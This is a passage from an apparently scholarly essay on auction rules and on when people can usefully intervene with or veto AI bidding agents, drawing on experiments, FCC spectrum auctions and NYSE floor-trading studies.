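To test whether the closing rule alone could produce this pattern, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, randomly assigned people to different rules. Each person took part in a series of two-bidder auctions, with private values between $6 and $10. Bidders could respond to each other's bids in the early stage, then place one last bid each in the late stage. Under the Amazon rule, a successful late bid reopened the early stage, and under the eBay rule, the auction ended after the late stage. Late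 bids had a 20 percent chance of being lost under the Amazon rule and in one version of the eBay rule. In the other eBay version, every late bid arrived.

At first, about 40 percent of bidders bid late under each rule. By the eighteenth auction, about 10 percent did so under the Amazon rule, 50 percent under the eBay rule when bids could get lost, and 80 percent under the eBay rule when they could not. Much of the late bidding was probably a response to people who raised their bids step by step. If bidders had been waiting mainly in the hope that a rival's bid would get lost, late bidding should have been less common when no bid could get lost, but it was more common.

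A soft close gives people better information as well as more time. Among experienced bidders in the experiment, the price at the end of the early stage under Amazon's soft-close rule was more than 90 percent of the final price. Under eBay's hard-close rule, it was about 70 percent when late bids could get lost, and less than half when they always arrived. Someone who checks the price shortly before a hard close may therefore base their decision on half the final price.

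Because of lost bids, some items also went to the bidder who valued them less. In the later auctions under the eBay rule, the higher-value bidder won 98 percent of the time when every late bid arrived, but 88 percent when some were lost. Over the whole experiment, the Amazon rule produced slightly higher revenue and slightly more wins for the higher-value bidder than any other format. Ariely and colleagues warn against applying these amounts to real sites, where more bidders compete and fewer bids fail.

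Language models react to the closing rule in the same direction as people do. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, bid in a simplified eBay-style market. The winner made their decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a hard close, compared with 2 of 30 with a soft close. This is a small test of one model, but it gives no reason to expect the rush at a hard close to go away when agents replace people.

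eBay has started to give up the hard close. On August 17, 2026 it moved every auction in Australia to a rule under which a bid in the last minute resets the clock to 60 seconds, as Shopifreaks' *eBay applies Extended Bidding to every auction in Australia on August 17* (2026) reported. eBay's announcement, which the trade blogger Steiner quotes, promises that buyers "can respond instead of being outbid at the last second". The company also reported higher final prices on many popular listings in its trials, so part of what buyers gain in time they may pay for in price. Elsewhere, eBay's help pages still described the feature as a limited test when the Australian change was announced.

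### Who goes last

In the shopping arrangements described so far, the agent narrows the options and the person decides at the end. This saves the person's attention, but the agent may already have removed the best option. It also requires sellers and rival bidders to wait for the person's decision, which they may not do.

*The Clock-Proxy Auction* (Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom, 2005) proposes the opposite order for large sales of related items, such as radio spectrum licences. People bid first, in clock rounds. The auctioneer announces a price for each item, bidders say what they would buy at those prices, and the auctioneer raises the price of any item that too many bidders want. A single proxy round follows, in which each bidder reports values for packages of items to a proxy, and the proxies' bids determine the result.

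An example shows why the last round helps. A government is selling licences for two regions, East and West. A western operator values West at $30 million, and an eastern operator values East at $50 million. A national operator values the pair at $70 million but has no use for either region alone.

1. Both prices rise together to $30 million, with everyone still bidding.
2. At $31 million the western operator drops out. Only the national operator now wants West, so its price stays there while East keeps rising.
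3. When East reaches $40 million, the pair costs $71 million and the national operator drops out too.

The eastern operator now has East, and nobody wants West at $31 million. Giving each region to its local operator would produce the highest total value, $80 million, but the clock phase has ended with an outcome worth only $50 million. The earlier bids still count in the proxy round. Each proxy keeps raising its bid on whichever package would give its principal the most surplus, until no losing proxy would bid higher. To win, the two local bids must together beat $70 million. The western proxy stops at $30 million and the eastern one continues to about $40 million, so each local operator wins its own region.

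People are good at learning from the clock rounds, because they can use rising prices to see which packages deserve careful study. They would be much worse at the last round, where bids for many overlapping packages must fit together. That round is also sealed, so nobody gains by waiting to see a rival's final bid, as an eBay bidder who lost to a last-second bid might wish to do.

Bidders can no longer react once they have sent their values to the proxies. They see nothing more until the result, so a firm that mistyped a value or would have reconsidered at $38 million cannot intervene. Their earlier choices also bind them, because the design's activity rule stops a firm from claiming a high value in the last round for a package it passed over when it was cheap. Without such a rule, bidders could sit out the clock rounds and leave the others without useful prices.

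Governments have used the combinatorial clock auction, a descendant of this design, to sell spectrum. Ausubel and Baranov, in *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, trace its use from Trinidad and Tobago in 2005 to nine other countries, including Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. In the last round, firms submit sealed bids on as many packages as they like, to improve their clock bids and add new packages.

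The separation between the rounds also causes problems. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, find that the format allows equilibria in which firms ask for more than they want, ask for less, or bid to hurt a rival. They attribute this to the format determining who wins separately from what the winners pay. Some of a firm's bids can then affect only its rivals' payments, so in theory the firm has no reason to make those bids honestly.

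In an MIT Media Lab experiment, people can step in between a vote by language models and the final count. The models vote on a question first, and the site publishes their result. According to MIT Media Lab's *How the Human Window Works*, a "human window" then opens in which people can vote for options themselves or delegate up to 95 percent of their vote to the models. When the window closes, the models receive the number of participants and may pass some of their own vote to the human group. The final count uses a method from *Propagational Proxy Voting* (Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues, 2025), which follows each fraction of a vote from delegate to delegate until it reaches an option.

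People in this design can see what the machines would do without them, which gives them something definite to correct. However, they do not get the last move, and few have taken part. MIT Media Lab's *Decision Round Dashboard* listed 16 decided rounds and one human participant in total. Low turnout is unsurprising for a small research site, but the chance to step in was not enough by itself to draw people.

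### Enough time to decide

For a person to have a real last decision, the time left must exceed the time they need to notice the request, read it and respond:

T > n + r + s

Here T is the time from the agent's request until the auction stops accepting bids, n is the time until the person notices the request, r is the time to read it and decide, and s is the time for the answer to reach the auction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risks, deciding and intervening, each of which takes up part of T.

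Say Ana notices a message on her phone after 30 seconds, thinks for 30 and needs 15 to enter a new limit. She needs 75 seconds. Soft closes vary widely in whether they give her that much after a rival's bid:

| Auction | Rule | Least time to answer a rival's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, around 2000 | Stays open until ten minutes pass without a bid | 10 minutes |
| eBay trading-card test | A bid in the last 2 minutes adds 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
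| Sotheby's online | A bid in the last minute adds 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| eBay Australia | A bid in the last minute resets the clock to 60 seconds | 1 minute |
| eBay Live | A bid in the last 5 seconds adds 5 seconds | 5 seconds |

eBay's *How bidding works* describes the trading-card test, and Sports Illustrated's *What collectors should know as eBay pilots extended bidding* gives the Sotheby's rule. The Sotheby's figure is lower than its extension suggests because a bid 61 seconds before the end triggers no extension at all. The eBay Live rule comes from cllct's *eBay's extended bidding test draws mixed reviews from card buyers, sellers, snipers*. Five seconds is plenty for software and almost useless to a person who is not already watching.

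The agent can gain some time by asking early. If Ana's limit is $100, it could alert her when the price passes $90. With $1 steps and a soft close, she would probably have several minutes before the bidding reached her limit, although a rival who enters $120 could push the price past it immediately. Asking about several auctions at once uses up this extra time. If five auctions close in the same minute and she needs 30 seconds to read and decide on each request, she needs at least two and a half minutes.

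Under a hard close, T can be near zero because a rival's bid may arrive in the last second, so the agent has to ask before it knows about that bid. If it asks at ten minutes to the hour whether Ana wants to continue at $70, her answer may be out of date by the close. It would do better to ask how high she would go if somebody bids at the last moment, and to place that maximum before the close. eBay's software asked her the same question at the start, but she can now base her answer on several days of bidding.

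## What a final veto does to a bid

Ana's last chance to step in comes after her agent has won. A final veto is a principal's right to refuse a purchase at that stage. eBay, where bids are binding, gives buyers no such right. Other auctions let a winner pay to back out, and some consumer laws let buyers withdraw. A veto changes how much the agent should bid and what the seller can expect to receive.

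### From a commitment to an option

The argument has four steps:

1. Ana learns something about the camera's value to her between winning it and paying for it.
2. If the news is good she pays, and if it is bad she refuses, so bad news no longer costs her anything.
3. Winning is therefore worth more to her than it would be if the bid bound her, and her agent should bid higher.
4. When she refuses, the seller still has the camera and may have lost the other bidders.

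The later steps depend on the first. If Ana already knows that the camera is worth exactly $100 to her, and her agent never bids above $100, she will never want to refuse the purchase.

Suppose instead that Ana owns some old lenses and does not know whether they fit this camera. The camera is worth $120 to her if they fit and $80 if they don't. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the manufacturer will tell her which is true the day after the auction. Ben bids $90, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. If Ana wins with a binding bid, she gains $30 or loses $10, an average gain of $10. If she wins with a free veto, she gains $30 or nothing, an average gain of $15. The veto gives her an option, which is a right to buy at $90 without an obligation, and this is worth $5 more to her than the binding bid.

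The veto also raises Ana's best bid. If she had to honor her agent's bid, she should stop at $100, the camera's expected value. With a free veto, she should still be willing to bid $105, because she gains $15 half the time and otherwise walks away. The same holds at any price below $120, so her maximum should be $120. If she sets it at $100, she misses every auction that ends between $100 and $120. Her best bid still does not depend on Ben's, but it no longer equals the camera's expected value.

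A deposit that she forfeits on refusing weakens the effect. With price p, deposit d and value v, Ana ends up with either v − p or −d, whichever is better. Her average result is

E[max(v − p, −d)] = E[v] − p + E[max(0, p − d − v)]

where E means the average over the possible values. The last term is what the veto adds.

| Deposit | Ana's average gain at a price of $90 | Does she refuse at $90 if the lenses don't fit? | Her best maximum bid |
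|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $15 | Yes | $120 |
| $5 | $12.50 | Yes | $115 |
| $10 | $10 | No reason to | $110 |
| $20 | $10 | No | $100 |

At a price of $90, a $10 deposit removes her reason to refuse an $80 camera, since she loses $10 whether she keeps it or not. But the deposit does not bring her maximum back to $100. At $105, keeping an $80 camera would lose her $25, so she would forfeit the $10 instead and still gain $2.50 on average. Her maximum returns to $100 only when the deposit reaches $20, the gap between the camera's average value and its lowest.

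### What a refusal costs the seller

The seller receives $90 from a binding bid. With a free veto, the seller receives $90 half the time and otherwise has to sell the camera again. If Ben has bought another camera by then and the best remaining offer is $70, the seller's average falls by $10 to $80, while Ana gains $5 from the veto.

Vetoes can also make an auction's closing prices overstate what the seller earns. If two bidders are both in Ana's position and both have free vetoes, each bids $120 and the sale closes at $120, compared with $100 under binding bids. But half of these sales then fall through, so the seller has to get $80 for each refused camera to average $100.

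Refusals are not always wasteful, however. If Ana's lenses don't fit the camera and the seller can resell it for $85, somebody else wants it more than she does. If the seller charged her the $5 shortfall, she would pay it to escape a $10 loss, and the seller would still end up with $90. If the camera would fetch only $70, the charge would be $20, so she would keep the camera.

In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) propose building such charges into contracts between software agents, so that either side can leave at any time by paying the other an agreed penalty. Both sides can gain from this. In the $85 case, raising the price to $91 and keeping the $5 penalty gives Ana an average of $12 instead of $10, and the seller $90.50 instead of $90.

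When both sides of a contract with exit penalties may want to leave, each has a reason to wait for the other to leave first, because the one who waits is then free and collects the penalty. So some contracts survive even though both sides would be better off ending them. Sandholm and Lesser prove that exit penalties can still raise both sides' expected gains, and can make possible deals that neither side would accept if it could not leave. They also note that an agent can save effort by bidding on a rough estimate of value and calculating carefully only if it wins. Their model covers a contract between two parties, though, and in an auction the losing bidders may not wait while the winner calculates.

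### The price of withdrawal in US spectrum auctions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which auctions radio licences in the United States, charges bidders for the shortfall and adds a percentage. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Competitive bidding mechanisms*, a bidder who withdraws a high bid during the auction owes the difference between that bid and the eventual winning bid. In one of the rules' examples, A withdraws a bid of $100, B then bids $95 and withdraws, and C wins at $90. A and B owe $5 each, which together covers the $10 difference.

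A winner who defaults after the auction closes owes any shortfall on resale plus an additional payment. The FCC sets the rate for this payment before each auction, at between 3 and 20 percent, or at 25 percent if bidders can bid on packages. The rate applies to the defaulted bid or the resale price, whichever is lower. At 20 percent, defaulting on a $100 licence that resells for $90 costs $10 plus $18, or $28. A firm would therefore default only if the licence had become worth less than $72 to it. Even if the licence resells for $110, the defaulter owes $20.

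These rules were tested after the sale of the AWS-3 mobile frequencies, which ran from November 2014 to January 2015. The FCC's *Enhancing National Security Through the Auction of AWS-3 Spectrum Licenses* (2025) describes the case. Two new companies, Northstar and SNR, won 702 of the 1,611 licences with bids of $13.3 billion. They claimed a 25 percent discount for very small businesses, worth $3.3 billion, although nearly all their money came from DISH Network, a large corporation. In August 2015 the FCC ruled that DISH controlled both companies and refused the discount, which raised their bill by a third.

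On October 1, 2015, the companies kept 505 licences and defaulted on the other 197, including some in New York, Boston and Chicago, according to TLP's *FCC Announces SNR and Northstar Wireless Selective Default* (2015). The FCC's *Notice of Interim Default Payment Obligation for Auction 97 Licenses* (2015) explains to SNR why it could keep some licences and default on others. The FCC had allowed this for earlier winners whose deposits covered both the licences they were keeping and a first instalment of the penalty. The FCC found no bad faith and did not bar SNR from later auctions. But it worried that SNR might be unable to pay a large shortfall years later, so DISH guaranteed the debt.

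A veto is more valuable when the bidder can apply it to each licence separately. Suppose Ana wins two licences at $90 each, and each independently turns out to be worth $80 or $120 with equal probability. Her average gain is $20 if she must buy both, $25 if she can refuse them only as a pair, and $30 if she can refuse either one.

The additional rate in the AWS-3 auction was 15 percent. The FCC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) gives the resulting amounts:

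| | Northstar | SNR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible shortfall (the full defaulted bids) | $2,226,129,000 | $1,210,905,600 | $3,437,034,600 |
| 15 percent payment, made in October 2015 | $333,919,350 | $181,635,840 | $515,555,190 |

The final bill depended on a resale that did not happen for more than ten years. Under a settlement signed days before the new auction began, the companies would owe only the shortfall on the total, and the $515.6 million would count towards it. If the spectrum had resold for $2.5 billion, they would have paid another $421 million, or $937 million in all. Under the ordinary rule, they would have paid at least $1.31 billion for the same resale total.

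The price held up in the new auction, which closed in June 2026 and raised $3.57 billion for 200 licences, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). All but three of the licences corresponded to the defaulted ones. In July the FCC (2026) told the companies that they owed nothing more, so leaving had cost them 15 percent of what they had bid.

The penalty was probably too small to cover the harm. The spectrum sat unused for nearly a decade, and a penalty based on the resale price doesn't account for delay. At 3 percent a year, the interest on $3.44 billion from October 2015 to July 2026 comes to about $1.3 billion, two and a half times what the companies paid. For the new auction, the FCC set the additional rate at 20 percent. The companies had the same choice as Ana, to pay in full or to pay the penalty, but their price went up after the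 auction, whereas she learns that the camera is worth less to her.

### Commitment towards rivals

A binding instruction can also change what other people do. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a house worth $20,000 to its only buyer, who wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" is not convincing when the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off, and the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

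An agent can commit a buyer to a maximum price, as the bet does. In Schelling's version, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for months. This works only if the seller can see the instruction and knows that nobody can change it in time. It can also backfire if the seller has made a similar commitment to $19,000, because neither side can then give way and both lose the deal. The bet is also weaker than it looks, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds a model on this idea that commitment comes from the cost of conceding.

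If the agent can phone the directors for a higher limit, the seller can hold out for $19,000 until the agent calls. An override that lets the principal raise the limit therefore destroys the advantage of delegating. A veto that only lets the principal reject a deal preserves that advantage and may even add to it. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks, so that management can see that the leaders could not accept less than $2 even if they wanted to.

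In an auction, a veto can undermine a different kind of threat, the threat to outbid a rival so that he stays out. Suppose the camera is worth $100 to Ana and $110 to Ben, the opening price is $50, and Ben would have to spend $3 to inspect the camera before bidding. If he expects Ana to stop at $100, he enters, wins at $100 and makes $7 after the inspection cost. If her agent is publicly and irrevocably set to bid up to $115, he cannot win at a profit, so he stays out and Ana pays $50. But if Ana has a final veto, Ben knows that she would refuse to pay $110 for a camera worth $100 to her and that the seller would then offer it to him, so the threat no longer keeps him out.

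Hidden instructions are harder to use in this way, since anyone can claim a strict limit. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concludes that a contract rivals cannot observe does not commit the principal if everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the usual problems between them, such as getting the agent to work hard. These conditions typically fail, and terms that deal with effort or risk can then commit the agent as a side effect.

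Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, describe a stronger result from earlier work, that hidden contracts can support any Nash equilibrium of the game the principals would have played themselves. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own plan, but the plans may rest on threats that a principal would not carry out. The result does not apply when a principal can override the agent, because it covers only contracts that nobody can renegotiate, and an override is a power to renegotiate.

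A principal could also publish the agent's limit and then quietly change it. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) study public contracts that the parties can always renegotiate in secret. They find that an announcement can still commit a principal in some games, depending partly on whether one agent doing more leads the other to do more, and partly on how the rival's actions directly affect the principal.

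Delay can also preserve some of the commitment. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001) models a seller whose intermediary can break off talks with a buyer to renegotiate its own instructions. Renegotiating takes time, so the seller keeps some of the advantage of delegating, and if the players are patient enough, the seller always gains by using the intermediary. This argument no longer applies if Ana can change her agent's limit instantly from her phone.

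In the standard second-price auction with private values, Ben's best bid is his own value whether or not Ana can override her agent, so she gains nothing by appearing committed to her bid. If she also knows her own value, she has no use for a veto. The override matters when rivals are deciding whether to enter, when the parties haggle, or when Ana is still unsure of her value at the close.

### A veto against the agent's mistakes

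The best reason for a veto is that agents make mistakes. Suppose Ana's agent buys fifty things a year for her and gets one badly wrong, at a loss of $60. If the seller loses $20 by taking that item back, a veto saves $40 overall, and the other forty-nine sellers are unaffected. Ana would be refusing one purchase in fifty, far fewer than half. But if she can veto for any reason, she can refuse a purchase because her old lenses don't fit as well as because her agent made a mistake.

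A fee for refusing a purchase separates mistakes from disappointments without anybody having to judge the bidder's reasons. If refusing costs $20, she will pay it to escape a $60 mistake but not a $10 disappointment. She still bears the first $20 of every mistake, including those that were the software maker's fault.

The alternative is a free veto on stated grounds. Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons to doubt contracts that depend on listed events, and all three apply here. People cannot foresee every event that should count. The list becomes unmanageable when it has to cover combinations of events. And if only one side can observe an event, that side may lie about it. For example, Ana could claim that her agent misunderstood her whenever she regretted a purchase.

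Under its procedures for the 2026 auction, the FCC changes the results of a closed round only if there is evidence that the bidding system failed. Bidders get no relief for their own errors or for problems with their hardware, software or internet connection. A bidding agent is the bidder's own software, so the bidder gets no relief for its mistakes either.

A somewhat wider ground for refusal could still be safe if an outsider can check it. Suppose Ana lodges her $100 limit with the auction site before bidding starts, and she may refuse only if her agent exceeds it. A bid of $140 is then plainly an error. She cannot refuse a $90 purchase just because her lenses don't fit, so $100 remains her best limit. The agent would have to take its limit from the lodged record. Otherwise, Ana could lodge $80, privately tell the agent $100, and regain her free option at any price above $80. Even under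 this rule, Ana would have to pay if the agent bought the wrong camera for $90, because the price is within her limit.

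## Whether people do better when they intervene

Intervening helps Ana only if her decision is better than the one her agent would have made. It might earn her more surplus, or increase the total surplus she shares with the people she deals with. She may also value feeling in control, even if it earns nobody anything. Experiments have measured all three, and the arrangement people like best is not the one that earns the most.

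### Advisor, Coach or Delegate

The most direct test used a bargaining game rather than an auction. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people were put into groups of three, and each group played three games. Players started with colored chips, whose values were private and differed from player to player. They took turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two players privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. Each game lasted nine turns, so each player made three offers and answered six.

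In each game, players could use one kind of help, always from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could revise before sending. The Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Delegate chose and made the move, and the player could read its reasoning but could not change or veto the move. Players chose on each turn whether to use the help, so they could delegate one offer and make the next by hand.

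Surplus in this table is a share of the most that the whole group could have gained.

| | No help available | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's surplus | 53.7% | 54.3% | 56.3% | 62.1% |
| Average player's surplus | 17.9% | 18.1% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| How often players used the help to make an offer | – | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| How often players used it to answer an offer | – | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
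| Players who would choose this option in future | 21% | 44% | 15% | 19% |

Groups did best with the Delegate, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The group gain of 8.4 points has an uncorrected p-value of 0.033, which means that a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time if the Delegate made no difference. But the researchers compared three kinds of help with the baseline, which made a chance finding more likely. The Holm-Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest of the three p-values by three, which gives 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The corrected value for the average player's gain is 0.20. The baseline figures also come from an earlier study of the same game, so the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to play without help.

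The Delegate may do better because it proposed more large, lopsided trades than people did. People in this game tend to propose equal swaps, which look fair but often miss trades that would benefit both players. Suppose a green chip is worth 80 cents to Ana and 50 cents to Ben, and a red chip is worth 20 cents to her and 40 cents to him. If Ana offers one red for one green, Ben declines because he would lose 10 cents. If they trade seven of her reds for three of his greens, she gains $1.00 and he gains $1.30. People who accepted the Delegate's offers gained more than people who accepted other offers.

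This could explain why players did well in the Delegate game without delegating. Those who never used the Delegate to make an offer averaged 21.8 percent, against 20.1 percent for those who did. Zhu and colleagues attribute about half of the Delegate's total benefit to these non-users and compare the Delegate to a market maker, a trader whose standing offers make it easier for others to trade.

The evidence for this benefit is also weak. The paper gives the p-value as 0.054 in one place and 0.033 in another, and neither value is significant after the correction. Players chose whether to delegate, so those who didn't may simply have been better bargainers. Players whose partners delegated more of their offers did not earn significantly more, although they should have if delegated offers were improving the market.

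The researchers suggest that the Advisor failed to help because people edited out its best offers. Players who asked for an offer sent it unchanged 70.6 percent of the time. Multiplying that by how often they asked shows that about 39 percent of all offers in the Advisor game were entirely the model's, compared with 48.5 percent in the Delegate game. That difference is small for a change said to have erased almost the whole benefit, so chance may account for part of the loss. Players resisted the Coach even more, keeping their original answer to an offer 96 percent of the time, even when the Coach disagreed.

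More than twice as many players preferred the Advisor to the Delegate. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Going by the averages in the table, a player who chose the Advisor over the Delegate would give up about an eighth of their surplus. That may be acceptable to someone who enjoys making the decisions. Choosing the Advisor may also have been sensible caution, because the instructions deliberately did not mention that the model had outperformed people in simulations. Players who trusted AI more before the games used it more.

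Unlike Project Deal, a marketplace for agents that allowed no human intervention, this experiment shows what people do when they can take back control. But people had little to contribute, because the chip values were fixed numbers that a program could use as easily as a person, and nobody's preferences changed during play.

### People and agents in double auctions

*Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM, 2001) reported the first experiments in which people and agents competed in the same auction. Earlier continuous double auctions with only people or only agents had come close to the largest possible total surplus. In the mixed auctions, the agents consistently gained more than the people, by about 20 percent according to a later summary. Trading also continued at prices far from equilibrium, the price at which buyers want exactly as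 much as sellers offer.

Ten years later, De Luca and Cliff ran similar contests with newer strategies and reported that agents using one of them, Adaptive-Aggressive, dominated (*Human-Agent Auction Interactions*, 2011). But the agents' advantage depends on the market. *For Better or For Worse* (Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study by Shachat and co-authors that reproduced IBM's result only when the agents were fast and the market was balanced. In the other conditions, people did better than fast agents.

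These contests show whether Ana could beat an agent, but she needs to know whether to trade alongside her own. *For Better or For Worse* tests this in a double auction for a financial asset. Each participant could launch one agent per round, choosing whether it posted prices or accepted other people's, and how much profit it required on each trade. Participants could not stop an agent once it was running, but they could also trade by hand. The agent always had access to the value of one more unit to its principal, so it could not make a losing trade.

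With manual trading alone, participants realized 55 percent of the possible gains. When agents were available, they realized 84 percent. The weakest third of manual traders improved most, from 5 to 74 percent of the benchmark for their own gains, while the strongest third fell from 108 to 98 percent. A score above 100 percent is possible because a skilled trader can capture part of someone else's gain. The agents gave skilled traders fewer chances to profit from other people's mistakes.

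People kept trading by hand, and manual orders made up 17 to 60 percent of the volume. The comparison does not show whether those orders helped, because agents did not trade alone in any round.

*Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) varied whether people could intervene. Students traded a security that paid dividends over several periods, a setting known for price bubbles. In one version, they could stop or replace their agents at any time. In another, they could not stop an agent after launching it, and in a third, they also paid a penalty if they took too long to launch one. A control group traded only by hand. The researchers expected that people who could not change their minds would plan more carefully, and that prices would stay closer to the security's true value.

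People who used agents earned no more on average than people who did not, but those who combined an agent with manual trading did earn more. Bubbles were as large and as frequent with agents as without them, whether or not people could stop the agents. In the early rounds, agents brought more sudden crashes and price surges.

That last result is the best evidence from these markets that people earn more when they intervene, but it has two weaknesses. Participants chose whether to intervene, so those who did may have been more skilled or more attentive. The security also paid the same dividends to whoever held it, so their higher earnings came largely at other participants' expense, and the market as a whole worked no better.

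### The closed trading floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) provides evidence from a real market where brokers on a trading floor still handle client orders in person, alongside electronic trading. On March 23, 2020, the NYSE closed the floor because of COVID-19 and kept the electronic market open. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) used the closure to measure what the people on the floor had contributed.

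Markets were in turmoil that month, so comparing trading before and after the closure would mix its effects with the pandemic's. The researchers instead compared the change in NYSE stocks with the change in similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. If the cost of trading rose by 6 cents on the NYSE and 5 cents on Nasdaq, for example, they would attribute only 1 cent to the closure.

The researchers measured cost by the spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell. Rearick's *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE* reports that spreads on NYSE stocks rose by 11 percent relative to the comparison stocks. Pricing errors grew by 2 to 6 percent, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). In the same article, Roesch gives two reasons: people on the floor pass on information that electronic trading does not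 carry, and clients can give a broker some freedom in how to handle an order. The exchange later reopened the floor in two different partial stages, from which the researchers conclude that talking in person helps to transfer valuable information.

The NYSE opens and closes each day with an auction that trades shares at a single price. In a 2020 draft quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the researchers found the largest effects around these two auctions. They argued that trading is least routine then and therefore hardest to automate. The abstract of the published version no longer includes this claim.

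In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) studied the closing auction during the same weeks and found that it generally improved without the trading floor. Ordinary traders had to submit their closing orders by 3:50 pm and could not change them after that. When the floor was open, its brokers could enter or cancel orders until ten seconds before the 4:00 pm close, and the exchange left those orders out of its public forecast of the closing price until 3:55.

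| Closing auction on the NYSE | Floor open | Floor closed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the final volume already matched just before 3:55 pm | 56% | 84% |
| Latest entry or change of a floor broker's order | 3:59:50 pm | No such orders |

The forecast price also became more accurate, by more than one percentage point relative to Nasdaq. These improvements disappeared when the floor reopened in May. The evidence on the closing price is less clear. While the floor was closed, the closing price moved slightly further from the last market price, by about 0.04 percentage points, but Hu and Murphy found no significant change in how much of these moves reversed overnight. A reversal would suggest that the closing price had been wrong.

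The two studies can both be right. One finds that trading cost less with people on the floor, and the other finds that the closing auction was easier to predict without their late orders. The right to act late is valuable to the clients who have it, but everyone else has to commit without knowing what those clients will do. Bidders who snipe on eBay put rivals who bid early at a similar disadvantage.

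The late orders also had more to do with the exchange's rules than with human judgment. *NYSE Closing Auction* (Lichoulas, 2025) reports that in August 2025 floor brokers began entering all of them through software that automates the job. The brokers kept their special access even though people no longer typed in the orders. The evidence on spreads is more informative about what people contribute, but it concerns professionals who spend all day on the floor talking to other professionals. Ana, checking her phone during lunch, has no comparable source of information about cameras.

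### What a person can add

Ana does know her own situation better than her agent does. Suppose the agent has a limit of $100 and is about to bid $90 when a friend offers to lend her a camera, so buying one is now worth only $70 to her. If she stops the bid, she avoids a $20 loss that the agent could not have prevented with more computing. She may also see in the seller's latest photos that the lens is scratched, which an agent that only follows prices would miss.

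Bots can, however, have an advantage in speed. *The role of bot bidding in micro purchase auctions* (18F, 2016) described an auction for a small US government software job, in which vendors competed to offer the lowest price. Two vendors used bots against each other and against people bidding by hand, and a bot placed the winning bid seconds before the deadline. In *Algo Trading Experiment*, an algorithm that accepted standing offers earned more than the human trader it replaced, because it reacted faster to news. People in its market earned less on average than people in markets without it, and total welfare did not change.

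But some agents are slow. The model in *Choose Your Agent* took about ten seconds to respond, and a stronger one took more than forty. An agent that needs this long to reason would miss a five-second closing window, just as Ana would.

People are also at a disadvantage when the task is arithmetic, as it was with the chips, and when the contest becomes exciting. Bidding fever is the urge to win even if it means bidding more than the item is worth to you. *Robot Auction Bidders Are Such Buzzkills*, from the Smith School of Business, describes research by Teubner, Adam and Riordan on whether software rivals change how people bid. Its title suggests that these rivals make bidding less exciting.

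Drichoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Bidding against the machine*, registered a larger test in January 2026 but have posted no results. They planned to have 1,080 people bid in second-price auctions for cooking oil and for tokens worth $4 or $5. Each group of four would include zero to three bots bidding random amounts from $0 to $8, and participants would know how many bots they faced. In theory the bots should make no difference, since bidding one's true value is best against any rivals. The tokens have a known value, so any bid above it would be a clear mistake.

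Outside the laboratory, a late increase is harder to judge. The buyer of eSnipe, who raised their bid by more than $10,000 with 14 seconds left, may have been carried away or may have decided that the business was worth more.

Ana can still work out whether the power to intervene is worth having. Say that she sometimes steps in with real news, as when her friend offers the loan, and saves $20. At other times she gets caught up in the bidding, raises her limit and pays $106 for a camera worth $100 to her. If a share q of her interventions are of the useful kind, her average gain from each is

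20q − 6(1 − q)

which is positive when q is above 23 percent. She could be wrong three times out of four and still come out slightly ahead, because her good interventions save more than her bad ones cost. If a fit of bidding fever cost her $40 instead of $6, two thirds of her interventions would have to be useful.

She can improve these odds by having her agent lower its limit or stop bidding as soon as she tells it to, but ask her what has changed before raising the limit. Learning that her old lenses fit the camera is a reason to pay more for it, but being outbid usually isn't. The exception is an item such as an antique, where a rival's bid may be evidence of its value.

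## Whether it pays to be honest with one's own agent

So far Ana has told her agent the truth. If the camera is worth $100 to her, she enters $100. But once agents learn from each other's bids, a principal can sometimes earn more by giving their own agent a false value, even when that agent works for them and does its job well.

### The reporting game

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, treat the choice of a report as a game between the principals:

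1. Each principal gives their agent a report, such as the value of an item or the cost of making one.
2. The agents play against each other many times, and each tries to do well according to the report it received.
3. Each principal receives the average result, counted at their true value or cost.

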